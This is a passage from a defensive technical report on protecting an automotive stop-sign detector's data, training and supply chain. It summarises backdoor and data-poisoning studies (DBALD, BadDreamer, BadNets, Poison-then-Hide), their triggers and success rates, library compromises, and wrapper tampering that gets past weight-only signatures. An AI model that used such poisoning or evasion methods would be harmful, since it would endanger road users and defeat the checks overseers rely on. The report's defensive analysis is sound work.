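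- **Fault tree analysis:** The team starts with an accident, such as a missed stop sign, and works back to possible causes in the data.
- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA):** The team starts with each thing that could go wrong in collection or labelling and works forward to its effect on the car.
- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA):** The team looks for unsafe interactions, for example when annotators change a rule and the people who built the test set never hear of it.

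All four depend on what the participants think of. The specification also focuses on accidents, since ISO gives its scope as output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. To include attackers, a team can ask who could cause each deviation on purpose and whether the TARA covers that person.

Part of verification is counting. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must have at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled fails. Such checks are easy to run, but a dataset full of wrong labels can pass them. Validation might show that the detector will encounter temporary stop signs at roadworks, which no requirement mentioned.

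The dataset needs maintenance for as long as the supplier may have to retrain the detector. Every corrected label creates a new version of the dataset, and the Tier-1 has to record which version each model was trained on.

The OEM can ask for the four results the clause requires: the lifecycle, the dataset requirements, the safety analyses and evidence from each step.

### Three recent poisoning studies

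Researchers have planted backdoors in several kinds of driving model by altering part of the training data. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Changan, did this to lane detectors with a method called DBALD. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video so that a second model can plan the car's path. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked models that steer the car directly and learn from recorded drives, each with a score called the reward. They used the movements of other cars as the trigger.

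| | Liao and colleagues | Shuai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four lane detectors | One world model and its path planner | Driving models trained on recorded drives |
| Trigger | Patch of mud or traffic cone | Oncoming delivery rider in yellow | Two cars moving around the victim in a set pattern |
| Share of data altered | 10% (1% to 15% in further tests) | 2.5% or 5% | 10%, plus as many decoy drives |
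| Success with the trigger | 67–76% on city roads, 81–95% on highways | 70% with 2.5% altered, 86% with 5% | Car fails to finish 56–100% of drives |
| Performance without the trigger | Accuracy 0.1 to 3.1 points lower | No loss in video quality or path accuracy | Reward up to 8% lower |
| Where tested | Public datasets and photographs from closed roads | Recorded video | Simulator |

The success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. In these studies, no poisoned model controlled a real car.

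**Lane detection.** Liao and colleagues used an image generator to paint the mud or cone into pictures of ordinary roads, and altered the labels so that the lanes disappeared, shifted sideways or turned. For shifts and turns, the success rate is the share of lane points that ended up where the attacker wanted them. With 1% of the images altered, the sideways shift succeeded at 64% and 68% of points on the two detectors tested. Liao and colleagues also photographed real cones and mud on closed roads and ran the pictures through a poisoned detector. The success rate was 57% with cones and 62% with mud, although the detector had never trained on images from those roads. This is the strongest evidence in the three studies that real objects can trigger a backdoor learned from edited pictures.

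To poison a world model, Shuai and colleagues inserted the trigger rider into the first four frames of a clip and left the next four without one. The model learned to expect such a rider to vanish. After training with 5% of these clips, it left the rider out of every predicted frame in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, it did so and the planner also kept going when it should have slowed down. The same system without poisoned data made both mistakes in 12.5% of tests, so the attack does not account for all of the 86.2%. A rider in blue caused both mistakes in 24.6% of tests, which suggests that the backdoor also reacts to similar riders. The appendix lists only 28 validation clips with the trigger for this setting, so the percentages may be based on few cases.

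Other cars' movements can trigger an attack. In one version, two cars overtake the victim at the same time, one on each side, and it suddenly turns left. Chen and colleagues also needed decoys, drives in which something similar happened and the victim behaved normally, because without them a single overtaking car was enough to set off the turn. The simulator gave the models processed information about their surroundings, so they did not have to recognise the other cars in camera images. The attack did not work against one simpler learning method on the hardest roads, where the car failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it.

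### How plausible the attacks are for a supplier

Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the training set and knows which lane detector the victim will use. The second assumption matters little. When they used the wrong detector to choose the trigger's position, the attack still reached 71%, compared with 77% with the right detector and 69% with random positions. A data seller who knows nothing about the Tier-1's model could therefore come close to the published results. So could a labelling firm, if the Tier-1 lets it send back images as well as labels.

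BadDreamer requires less of the attacker, who adds clips to the data a developer uses to adapt an existing world model and does not touch the planner or its training data. Anyone who sells driving video could do this. The stop-sign detector is not exposed to this attack because it processes single frames and is trained with labels. However, an OEM that buys a newer system built around a world model should ask where the video came from.

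Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as an outside labelling firm with access to the whole dataset. That is unlikely, because the attack changes the victim's recorded steering and rewards, and annotators who draw boxes around signs do not normally handle either. A company that sells recorded drives or one of the developer's own employees is a more likely attacker. The attacker must also get two cars into position around a victim on a real road.

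The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The directorate gives no figure for carmakers and does not say how the organisations noticed the poisoning, so the statistic is a poor basis for a feasibility rating.

### Defences and what gets past them

The directorate considers prevention often more effective than detection, because poisoned data is hard to recognise in a large dataset. For the Tier-1, prevention starts with an origin record for every image, showing who filmed it, where, when and with which camera, and who has changed its label since. If a source turns out to be bad, the Tier-1 can remove everything that came from it. But the seller writes the first entries, so a dishonest seller can invent them.

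The Tier-1 can detect changes to an image after receiving it by storing a hash, or file fingerprint, on receipt and checking it again before training. It can also use hashes to keep the labelling firm from altering the training images. The firm receives copies and returns only labels, which the Tier-1 attaches to its own originals. A bribed annotator can then only mislabel pictures that already contain the trigger. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 of their clean images and mud-like patches in none, too few for even the smallest attack they tested.

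Access control can further reduce a single annotator's influence. If the 43 classes were equally large, about 1,200 of the 52,000 images would show stop signs. With images assigned at random to 50 annotators, each would label about 24 stop signs, while an annotator who could choose images might label all 1,200. Random assignment does little to stop an attacker who is a supervisor and can edit everyone's work, so the system should also require a second person to approve bulk changes.

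Having an independent second firm label the same data can expose falsified labels, but it is expensive. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that labelling nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 city scenes, took about 7,937 hours and cost $100,000. The Tier-1 supplier can save money by having the second firm label only the stop signs and the signs that people confuse with them.

However, two firms that start from the same program's suggestions may make the same mistakes. Using more annotators does not find every object either. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people for the class of each object, yet their improved KITTI labels still missed 11.6% of the visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the original labels. A BadDreamer clip would pass a second firm's check because it contains no wrong label for that firm to contradict. A reviewer would have to play the clip and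 notice that the rider vanishes.

Outlier detection software ranks suspicious labels so that reviewers can check them first. The program in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) found 18 of the 24 objects that annotators had missed in one scene. It also found a motorcycle, close to the car, that the company's own audit had overlooked. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes a similar tool, based on a model that handles images and text, which found 39 errors in KITTI's test set.

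*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that up to 66% of pedestrian label errors in KITTI went undetected, and that careless relabelling can add more errors than it removes. Penquitt and colleagues found that tools that performed well on artificial label errors performed poorly on real ones. A Tier-1 should therefore ask a tool's vendor for results on real errors.

Deliberate changes can be harder still to spot. Liao and colleagues tested their altered pictures on an image-and-text model, which flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Three detectors of AI-generated images caught fewer than 3% of the pictures with mud. These tools checked only the pictures, but the lane labels were also wrong, by 60 pixels in the sideways attack. A reviewer who compared the labels with the road would have a better chance of spotting the changes.

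To build a trusted reference set, the Tier-1 films a small collection of images itself, has several people label them and stores them securely. It can slip some of these images into the labelling firm's batches to measure the annotators' accuracy. It can also train a separate detector on each supplier's data and compare the detectors' results on the reference set, much as the directorate suggests. These checks work well for careless labelling but would probably miss a backdoor, because the Tier-1 does not know which sticker triggers it and so cannot include that sticker in the reference images.

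### How many images an auditor has to check

Hawkins has developers check random samples of the labels. The size of the sample determines what they can expect to find. If somebody has altered a share p of the items, a random sample of n items contains at least one altered item with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the images has been altered, each random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, or 52 of the 52,000 images, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one altered image, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Checking 3,000 images at half a minute each takes 25 hours.

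The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises an altered item on sight. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of them, p × r replaces p in the formula. The table gives the approximate sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

| Share of data altered | Reviewer recognises all | Reviewer recognises half | Reviewer recognises 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 1,000 |
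| 1% | 300 | 600 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 100,000 |

The right-hand column corresponds to the rate at which the image-and-text model flagged the mud patches. Its last figure is nearly twice the size of the dataset, so even a check of every image could fail. The left-hand column is more reassuring, because a reviewer who recognised the changes would probably find one among 300 images even at 1%, the smallest share in the three studies. Showing reviewers what tampering looks like may therefore achieve more than enlarging the sample.

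An auditor can also focus on the images that an attacker would gain most from altering. Suppose an attacker has relabelled fifty stop signs as speed limits. The altered images make up about 0.1% of the dataset but 4% of the 1,200 images that show a stop sign, so a random sample of 75 of those 1,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Selecting images by label would miss the altered ones, because they are now labelled as speed limits. Instead, the auditor can use a detector trained on other data to find everything that looks like a stop sign, whatever its label. Checking all 1,200 images takes only ten hours.

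An auditor who finds a wrong label should look up who entered it and check that person's other work. Mistakes scattered over many classes suggest carelessness. If the mistakes all label stop signs as speed limit signs, and the stop signs all have the same yellow sticker, they may be deliberate, and the Tier-1 supplier should stop training and call its security staff.

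## Protecting the training process

Even if the images and labels are sound, someone can still interfere with the detector while the Tier-1 trains it. Suppose an engineer there logs in to the company's cloud account on a Monday evening and starts a rented machine. The machine installs software libraries, copies the dataset, loads the purchased truck-perception weights and runs the training script. Every hour, the script saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. On Wednesday, the engineer chooses the best checkpoint and stores it with a few small files that other programs need in order to use it.

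The finished model depends on the purchased weights, the libraries, the scripts, the cloud account and the stored files. Attackers have compromised most of these at other companies, and researchers have shown how the rest could be attacked. None of the cases below happened at a car supplier.

### BadNets and the dishonest trainer

The concern about outsourced training goes back to an experiment with stop signs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who specifies a model's architecture, has an outside company train it and accepts the returned weights if they score well on images the trainer has never seen. An OEM that buys a stop-sign detector is in much the same position.

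The researchers took the role of the party that trains the model. They had 8,612 images of American road signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning. In some of the training images, they pasted a small yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower onto the signs, and they labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. They used a standard detector without changing its architecture.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
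|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, so a customer who looked only at that figure would probably have accepted all three models. However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by about 4 to 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop, but only if they knew what an untampered model would score.

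Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a single photograph, and the model was not controlling a car.

A dishonest trainer has more freedom than a bribed annotator, because the trainer can change the images, labels, training procedure and weights. Anyone who steals the login to the Tier-1 supplier's cloud account gets the same freedom.

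### Whether a backdoor survives retraining

The Tier-1 is also a customer, since it starts from weights that another company trained. Gu and colleagues tested this situation by taking a backdoored model trained on American signs and retraining it on clean images of Swedish signs. They kept the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retrained only the last three layers.

Without the trigger, the retrained model classified 74.9% of Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model built from clean weights. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean model. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The trigger still reduced the model's accuracy, but the test did not show that an attacker could choose which sign the model would output.

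Retraining every layer of a model is more likely to remove a backdoor than retraining only some. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, cite an earlier attack that worked 99% of the time when the victim left some layers unchanged and never when the victim retrained them all. Their own attack survives full retraining. The attacker collects a small dataset for the same kind of task, uses it to simulate the victim's retraining, and designs a trigger that works on the resulting models. The attacker then trains the model on the ordinary task and the backdoor together. Further training suppresses the backdoor, so the published weights behave normally even when the trigger is present. When the victim retrains the model, the backdoor returns, even if all the victim's images are clean.

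The attack succeeded in up to 97% of cases. In one test, the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial photographs. After the victim's retraining, the trigger caused one type of model to classify 87% of the pictures of other places as parking lots, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack of this kind.

Jin and colleagues have published their method and code, which weakens the case for rating the tampered pretrained model "low" in the threat analysis. Testing the purchased weights before retraining would not reveal such a backdoor, so tests have to cover the finished model as well. However, their experiments used image classifiers and no road signs, and the attacker has to guess the victim's task. The trigger is also a pattern spread over the whole image, which is much harder to produce on a street than a sticker. Even so, "medium" now looks easier to defend than "low".

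### Libraries, scripts and cloud accounts

Purchased weights can do harm even without a backdoor, because some file formats can contain program code. In February 2024, researchers reported that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models, ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists this among several recent incidents.

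One study measured how much outside software AI systems use by tracing the dependencies of 48 common open-source projects, meaning the libraries each project needs and the further libraries those need. The total came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The selection includes software for running language models, so a traffic-sign detector needs less, but still far more than a Tier-1 supplier could read.

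In December 2024, attackers compromised the Ultralytics library for YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. A Tier-1 supplier might well use this library. The script that automatically packaged each new version had a flaw that let outsiders insert commands. According to *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024), someone had already reported the flaw. The attackers used it to put a malicious version on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which Python programmers install libraries.

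Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours and the second for one hour. Two days later, the attackers published two more versions directly, bypassing the packaging script. The added code ran a cryptocurrency miner whenever somebody created a YOLO model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an official advisory, the code was in the PyPI packages but not in the project's public source code, so an engineer reviewing the source would not have found it.

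These attackers wanted computing time. The same access would have let them copy a Tier-1's dataset or alter its weights.

Other attackers look for logins. In 2022, somebody uploaded a package called "torchtriton", the name of a component of the training library PyTorch, that stole data about the computers that installed it. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre include this attack in their list of notable attacks. Early in 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, it stole cloud logins and other access keys.

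LiteLLM was attacked again in October. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft of logins to a startup hook, which is code that Python runs every time it starts, whether or not a program uses the library. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had stolen access tokens and used them both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person to approve each release does not help if attackers can give that approval with a stolen token.

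The next target, in November, was Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the official package in about half an hour. The code again ran every time Python started and searched for the keys to Microsoft's cloud and to automatic build scripts, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

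An engineer who tries LiteLLM or the Agent Framework on the training machine exposes every login stored there, even if the team needs neither tool to train its sign detectors. With the right login, an attacker can replace a checkpoint without interfering with the training run.

### Stored checkpoints and the files around them

Once the detector is a file in cloud storage, editing that file can be enough to strengthen an existing backdoor, as Gu and colleagues showed. In their model trained on US signs, they found the units that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. After the model was retrained on Swedish signs, its accuracy on signs with the trigger was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the edit. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so an attacker has to weigh a stronger backdoor against the risk that a buyer will notice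 the drop.

A file fingerprint reveals an edit like this only if somebody checks the file against it. Gu and colleagues found a model whose published fingerprint did not match its file in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained models. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. The owner had probably changed the model and forgotten to update the fingerprint. Another 22 entries had no fingerprint.

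Checking that the weights match is not enough, because the files stored with them also affect what the car does. For the stop-sign detector, these files include a script that resizes each image, a list of class numbers and their names, and a settings file with the minimum confidence for reporting a sign. Anyone who raises that minimum for stop signs makes the car miss more of them without changing the weights.

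In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng tested this kind of tampering on 15 models that process text, or text and images. They left each model unchanged and altered two files around it: the wrapper, a script that prepares the input and processes the output, and a settings file. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two fingerprints in the settings file, one calculated from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. Whenever the model produced an answer, the wrapper recalculated both fingerprints and changed the answer, for example by adding a banner, only if both matched. A reviewer who reads only one of the two files is unlikely to work out what they do together.

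In the main comparison, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of the five models' answers. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings files were not, it was still visible in 75% to 82%. The drop has to do with how the tests formatted and filtered the answers, not with the signature, which did not cover the altered files. A check on the weights alone misses the attack because the weights are unchanged. If the signature covers the whole bundle, the altered wrapper no longer matches and the bundle fails the check.

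The attack as tested works only if the secret key is on the computer that runs the wrapper, so the attacker needs a way to put it there. The study also did not include detectors like those in cars. But the altered threshold needs no key, and a check on the weights alone misses that change too.

### How the controls work

Some file formats store a model as instructions for rebuilding it, which the computer runs when it loads the file. A safe format such as Safetensors stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no instructions to run. If the truck-perception weights arrive in an unsafe format, the Tier-1 can convert them once on a separate machine that holds no logins or data.

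To pin its dependencies, the Tier-1 lists the exact version and fingerprint of every library, including the ones that other libraries need, and the installer rejects anything else. A Tier-1 whose list named an earlier version of Ultralytics would not have installed the miner. The Tier-1 still has to update its libraries from time to time, because old versions have known flaws. Waiting a few days before installing a new version is an easy precaution when a malicious one stays available for only 12 hours, though urgent security fixes need an exception.

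An isolated build environment is a training machine that starts from a fixed copy of its software, takes its inputs from an internal store and has no internet connection. Its login expires after the run and can't overwrite older checkpoints. A malicious library could still run there, but it would have difficulty downloading more code or sending anything out.

To sign a model, a program calculates a cryptographic hash of the complete bundle and signs it with a private key, preferably one that never leaves separate hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Cars use the same technique to check updates.

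A signed training record lists the files that went into a training run and the files that came out, along with their fingerprints. The training platform itself creates and signs the record. A bill of materials is a broader inventory of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models and datasets.

| Control | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
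|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Loading the weights runs no code hidden in the file | The weights contain a backdoor |
| Pinned dependencies | The machine installed exactly the library versions on the list | A version on the list is malicious or has a flaw |
| Isolated build environment | Nothing reached the run except the approved inputs, if the isolation held | An approved input is bad |
| Signed model | Someone with the key released these files, and nobody has changed them since | Somebody tampered with them before the signing, or stole the key |
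| Signed training record | According to the platform, this data and these weights produced this model | The data is poisoned, or the platform's operator lied |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier claims to have used | Entries are missing or false |

### A record for the stop-sign detector

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that produces a signed record and a bill of materials together. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but cannot run any other code on the machine. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, calculates fingerprints of all inputs and outputs, and signs the result. A buyer can later submit the record, or any file it lists, to check whether it still matches.

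In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files. Producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were small jobs on one ordinary computer, but the results suggest that the time needed to keep records is no reason to go without them.

A shortened record for Monday's run might look like this, with invented values:

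| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Stop-sign detector 3.2 |
| Weights | Safetensors file, fingerprint 7c1e…90ab |
| Files around the weights | Resizing script 5d02…, class list 88fa…, confidence settings 1b6c… |
| Training data | Dataset version 14, 52,000 images, batches 1 to 40, fingerprint e390… |
| Starting weights | Truck perception 2.1, seller's name, fingerprint 04bd…; seller's training record: none |
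| Training script | Version a41f, with the reviewer's name |
| Libraries | List of 212 packages, fingerprint c77e… |
| Machine | Container image 2f9a…, eight graphics processors, no internet connection |
| Settings | 80 passes through the data, random seed 1107 |
| Test result | Found 492 of 500 stop signs in test set 6 |
| Signature | Training platform's key, Wednesday, 14:10 |

If the labelling firm reports years later that batch 31 contains wrong labels, the Tier-1 can use the record to look up which models it trained on that batch. This may be the record's greatest practical value. The record does not protect against the wrong labels themselves, because they are part of dataset version 14 and so the fingerprint and the record are both correct. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would get past their platform.

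The entry for the starting weights lets the OEM confirm that the Tier-1 used the file it bought, but it doesn't show how the seller made the file. Even if the seller had its own record, AIBoMGen cannot yet link the two records. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, existing frameworks for such records cannot represent a model with several ancestors at different companies. Until that changes, the Tier-1 can ask the seller for its record and store the two together.

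If the Tier-1 supplier runs the platform and holds the signing key, a dishonest administrator there can sign a false record. An independent laboratory could hold the key instead. Vandendriessche and colleagues designed their platform as a neutral observer and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

AIBoMGen, a proof of concept, limits engineers to a few approved training procedures for classification and regression. A detector that draws boxes around objects would probably need a new one. Some other projects use processors with a protected area that can certify which code ran there. This would give engineers more freedom to write their own scripts, but these processors must be bought specially, and researchers have found ways to extract information from them.

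### Repeating a training run

For ordinary software, an auditor can sometimes use a stronger check by recompiling the published source code and comparing the result's fingerprint with that of the supplied program. If the fingerprints match, the program came from that source, and the auditor doesn't have to rely on the maker's word.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a fingerprint cannot show that a checkpoint came from the procedure in its record, because nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit. Some of the randomness in training is deliberate. The script shuffles the images, for example, although it can repeat the shuffle from a recorded seed. Rounding is harder to control. If a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right and to 1,001 when it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, in an order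 that can vary, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps.

Training software can often perform its calculations in a fixed order, though this slows training. Two runs on the same type of machine with the same libraries may then match exactly. An auditor who repeats the training within weeks may get such a match, but this is unlikely after five years, when the cloud provider has replaced its machines.

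Some steps before and after training can be repeated exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model from one format to another normally gives the same output each time, so the auditor can repeat the conversion and expect an identical fingerprint. The auditor can also rebuild dataset version 14 from its batches and expect its fingerprint to match.

The auditor can check the training itself by replaying a short part of it. The Tier-1 first hands over the fingerprints of all its hourly checkpoints. The auditor then picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and trains for an hour with the recorded images and settings. The result will differ slightly from the later checkpoint, so the auditor repeats the hour a few times to learn how much difference is normal. Weights that somebody had multiplied by 20 would stand out, but the effect of a few extra images might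 not. The method also requires the Tier-1 to keep every checkpoint and a record of the order of the images.

Retraining the whole model several times is simpler but gives weaker evidence. Suppose five new models miss between 6 and 11 of the 500 stop signs in the test set. A released model that misses 8 is consistent with the training record, and one that misses 25 was probably trained with different data or settings. But a backdoor may have little effect on accuracy for ordinary images. The BadNets model with the yellow square scored only 0.7 points below the clean model on average, so it might well have passed this check.

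An auditor who doubts the old file can also ask for a new model instead of reconstructing the file's history. The Tier-1 trains the new model while the auditor watches the inputs and keeps the key, and the OEM then tests and releases it. This takes computing time and a full round of tests. It rules out secret changes to the script or the checkpoints, but it doesn't protect against poisoned data or a backdoor in the purchased weights. For a detector connected to the brakes, the OEM could require a witnessed training run for the version that goes on sale.

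### How widely companies use these controls

The best figures on the completeness of AI bills of materials come from public models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports on bills of materials generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every file contained the fields that the format requires, so a valid bill of materials may give a buyer very little information.

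Only 39% of the files named a dataset. Nearly all had text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder there. None had an entry about how the developers trained the model, though this may be partly due to the program that generated the files. Most of the models produce text. Of the files for the 1,082 image classifiers, which are closer to a sign detector, about 84% named a dataset. However, a dataset's name is of limited use without a version and a fingerprint.

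Vandendriessche and colleagues say that adoption of AI bills of materials is limited, and cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. They add that commercial training services such as Amazon's SageMaker generate no cryptographic evidence of how a model was made. A Tier-1 supplier that rents such a service would have to add the signed record itself.

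No comparable figures exist for carmakers or their suppliers. Of the organisations at the workshop held by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Some participants came from the automotive industry, but the results are not broken down by industry. Erfan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to companies' private collections, where a Tier-1 would keep its models and where the records could be better or worse than the public ones. Before signing a contract, an OEM can check its own supplier by asking for the record of an earlier training run and three of the files listed in it, then checking that the files' fingerprints match the record.

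## Testing a supplier's model before accepting it

The training record for version 3.2 of the stop-sign detector gives only one test result, in which the model found 492 of 500 stop signs. The OEM cannot tell from this figure whether the detector is good enough for its car. It doesn't know who chose the 500 images or whether each shows a different sign, and nobody has yet worked out how many misses the car can tolerate. The OEM therefore needs its own test, with limits based on the car's requirements.

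### Where the stop-sign requirements come from

Hawkins sets three requirements for the detector:

- It must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Deriving the 95% figure starts with an analysis of the whole car. Safety engineers follow ISO 26262 to decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide that by the number of stop signs it will meet in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. Hawkins gives no figures for this step. Suppose the engineers allow one miss in 50,000 miles and the car meets 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles. It may then miss one sign in 1,000, or 0.1%. Even at that rate,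 100,000 such cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would miss 20,000 signs a year, so the limit makes sense only if the driver, a map or some other safeguard catches nearly all of them.

Next, the engineers work out how often the detector has to succeed in single frames. This depends on the camera's frame rate and on how many detections the decision software needs before it brakes. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. A car at 80 km/h that slows by 3.5 metres per second every second needs about 70 metres to stop. That leaves about 10 metres, which the car covers in less than half a second. A miss in those first frames matters more than one close to the sign, but both count equally toward the 95%.

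Hawkins's limit on false detections could mean that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one, or that it must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. The first reading is more plausible, but it still allows 18 frames with false detections a minute at 30 frames per second, so the tracking software has to discard isolated detections. The OEM and the Tier-1 should agree on the meaning before the test.

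The 1.2 metres helps the car determine which road a sign applies to. If the car misplaces a sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway, it may brake on the motorway.

For development, Hawkins combines all three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score covers missed signs, false alarms and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. It is useful for comparing candidate models, but a good result on false alarms can offset a poor one on missed signs, so an acceptance test should check each requirement separately. The score also measures position by overlap in the picture, so somebody has to show what a given overlap means in metres.

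### Why the unit to count is the approach

A car at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover the last 80 metres before a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 170 frames in that time. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row would be negligible, at about one in ten trillion.

But the frames from one approach show the same sign in the same light, behind the same branch and through the same dirty windscreen, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose a test contains 100 approaches of equal length, and the detector finds the sign in every frame of 95 approaches and in no frame of the other five. It succeeds in 95% of frames and meets the requirement as written, but the car may have driven through five junctions without stopping.

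The OEM should therefore score each approach to a stop sign as a pass or a fail. An approach fails if the tracking software has not confirmed the sign by the last point at which the car can brake comfortably. The OEM can still calculate the share of successful frames, but separately for each approach, because an average over all approaches could hide five in which the model did not detect the sign.

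Approaches to signs can also depend on each other. Driving past one sign 50 times mostly tests the model on that sign. For 3,000 independent trials, the OEM needs close to 3,000 different signs, filmed on many days with several cars.

### How many approaches the test needs

The calculation is the one for sampling labels. If the detector fails in a share p of approaches, it gets through n independent approaches without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean result leaves plausible, the OEM sets this probability to 5%:

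(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 approaches with no failures, the OEM can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a detector with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. Showing a rate below 0.001% would take 300,000 approaches, which is a good reason not to let safety depend on the detector alone.

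| Requirement | What counts as a failure | Test without failures | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software has not confirmed the sign by the braking point | 3,000 approaches | It misses fewer than 0.1% of signs |
| False detection | The software confirms a stop sign that does not exist | 30,000 miles | Fewer than one false sign per 10,000 miles |
| Position | The confirmed position is more than 1.2 metres off | The same 3,000 approaches | It misplaces fewer than 0.1% of signs |

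A test that allows no failures often rejects good detectors. A detector that misses 0.05% of signs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss. The OEM can allow some failures if it lengthens the test to about 4,750 approaches for one failure, 6,300 for two or 10,500 for five. The same detector would pass the five-failure test a little more than half the time.

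The companies have to choose the length of the test in advance. The 95% no longer holds if the OEM keeps adding approaches until the results look right, or if the Tier-1 corrects the model after a failure and repeats the test on the same recordings.

### Data the supplier has never seen

The best test recordings come from the OEM's own cars, with the production camera in its final position, on roads the Tier-1 has not filmed. The OEM withholds these recordings from the Tier-1 and runs the detector on the vehicle's chip, since converting the weights may have changed the results. It can then give the Tier-1 the number of failures and a general description, such as "four signs in low sun". Once the OEM hands over the images, they become training data, and it needs new ones to test the next version.

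The recordings also have to resemble the roads where customers will drive. Hawkins wants the training data to have the same number of examples of every sign, but he advises against balancing the verification data this way. His verification set includes extra images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

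A test set full of difficult images gives a misleading failure rate for ordinary driving, so the OEM needs two sets. One follows normal traffic and gives the overall failure rate, and the other concentrates on difficult conditions. The second set is needed because the overall rate is a poor guide to any single condition. If only 60 of 3,000 approaches took place at night in heavy rain and the model failed in none of them, the OEM can conclude only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 5%. To show a rate below 1% in each of ten conditions, it needs 300 approaches per condition without a failure.

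### Finding the point where the detector fails

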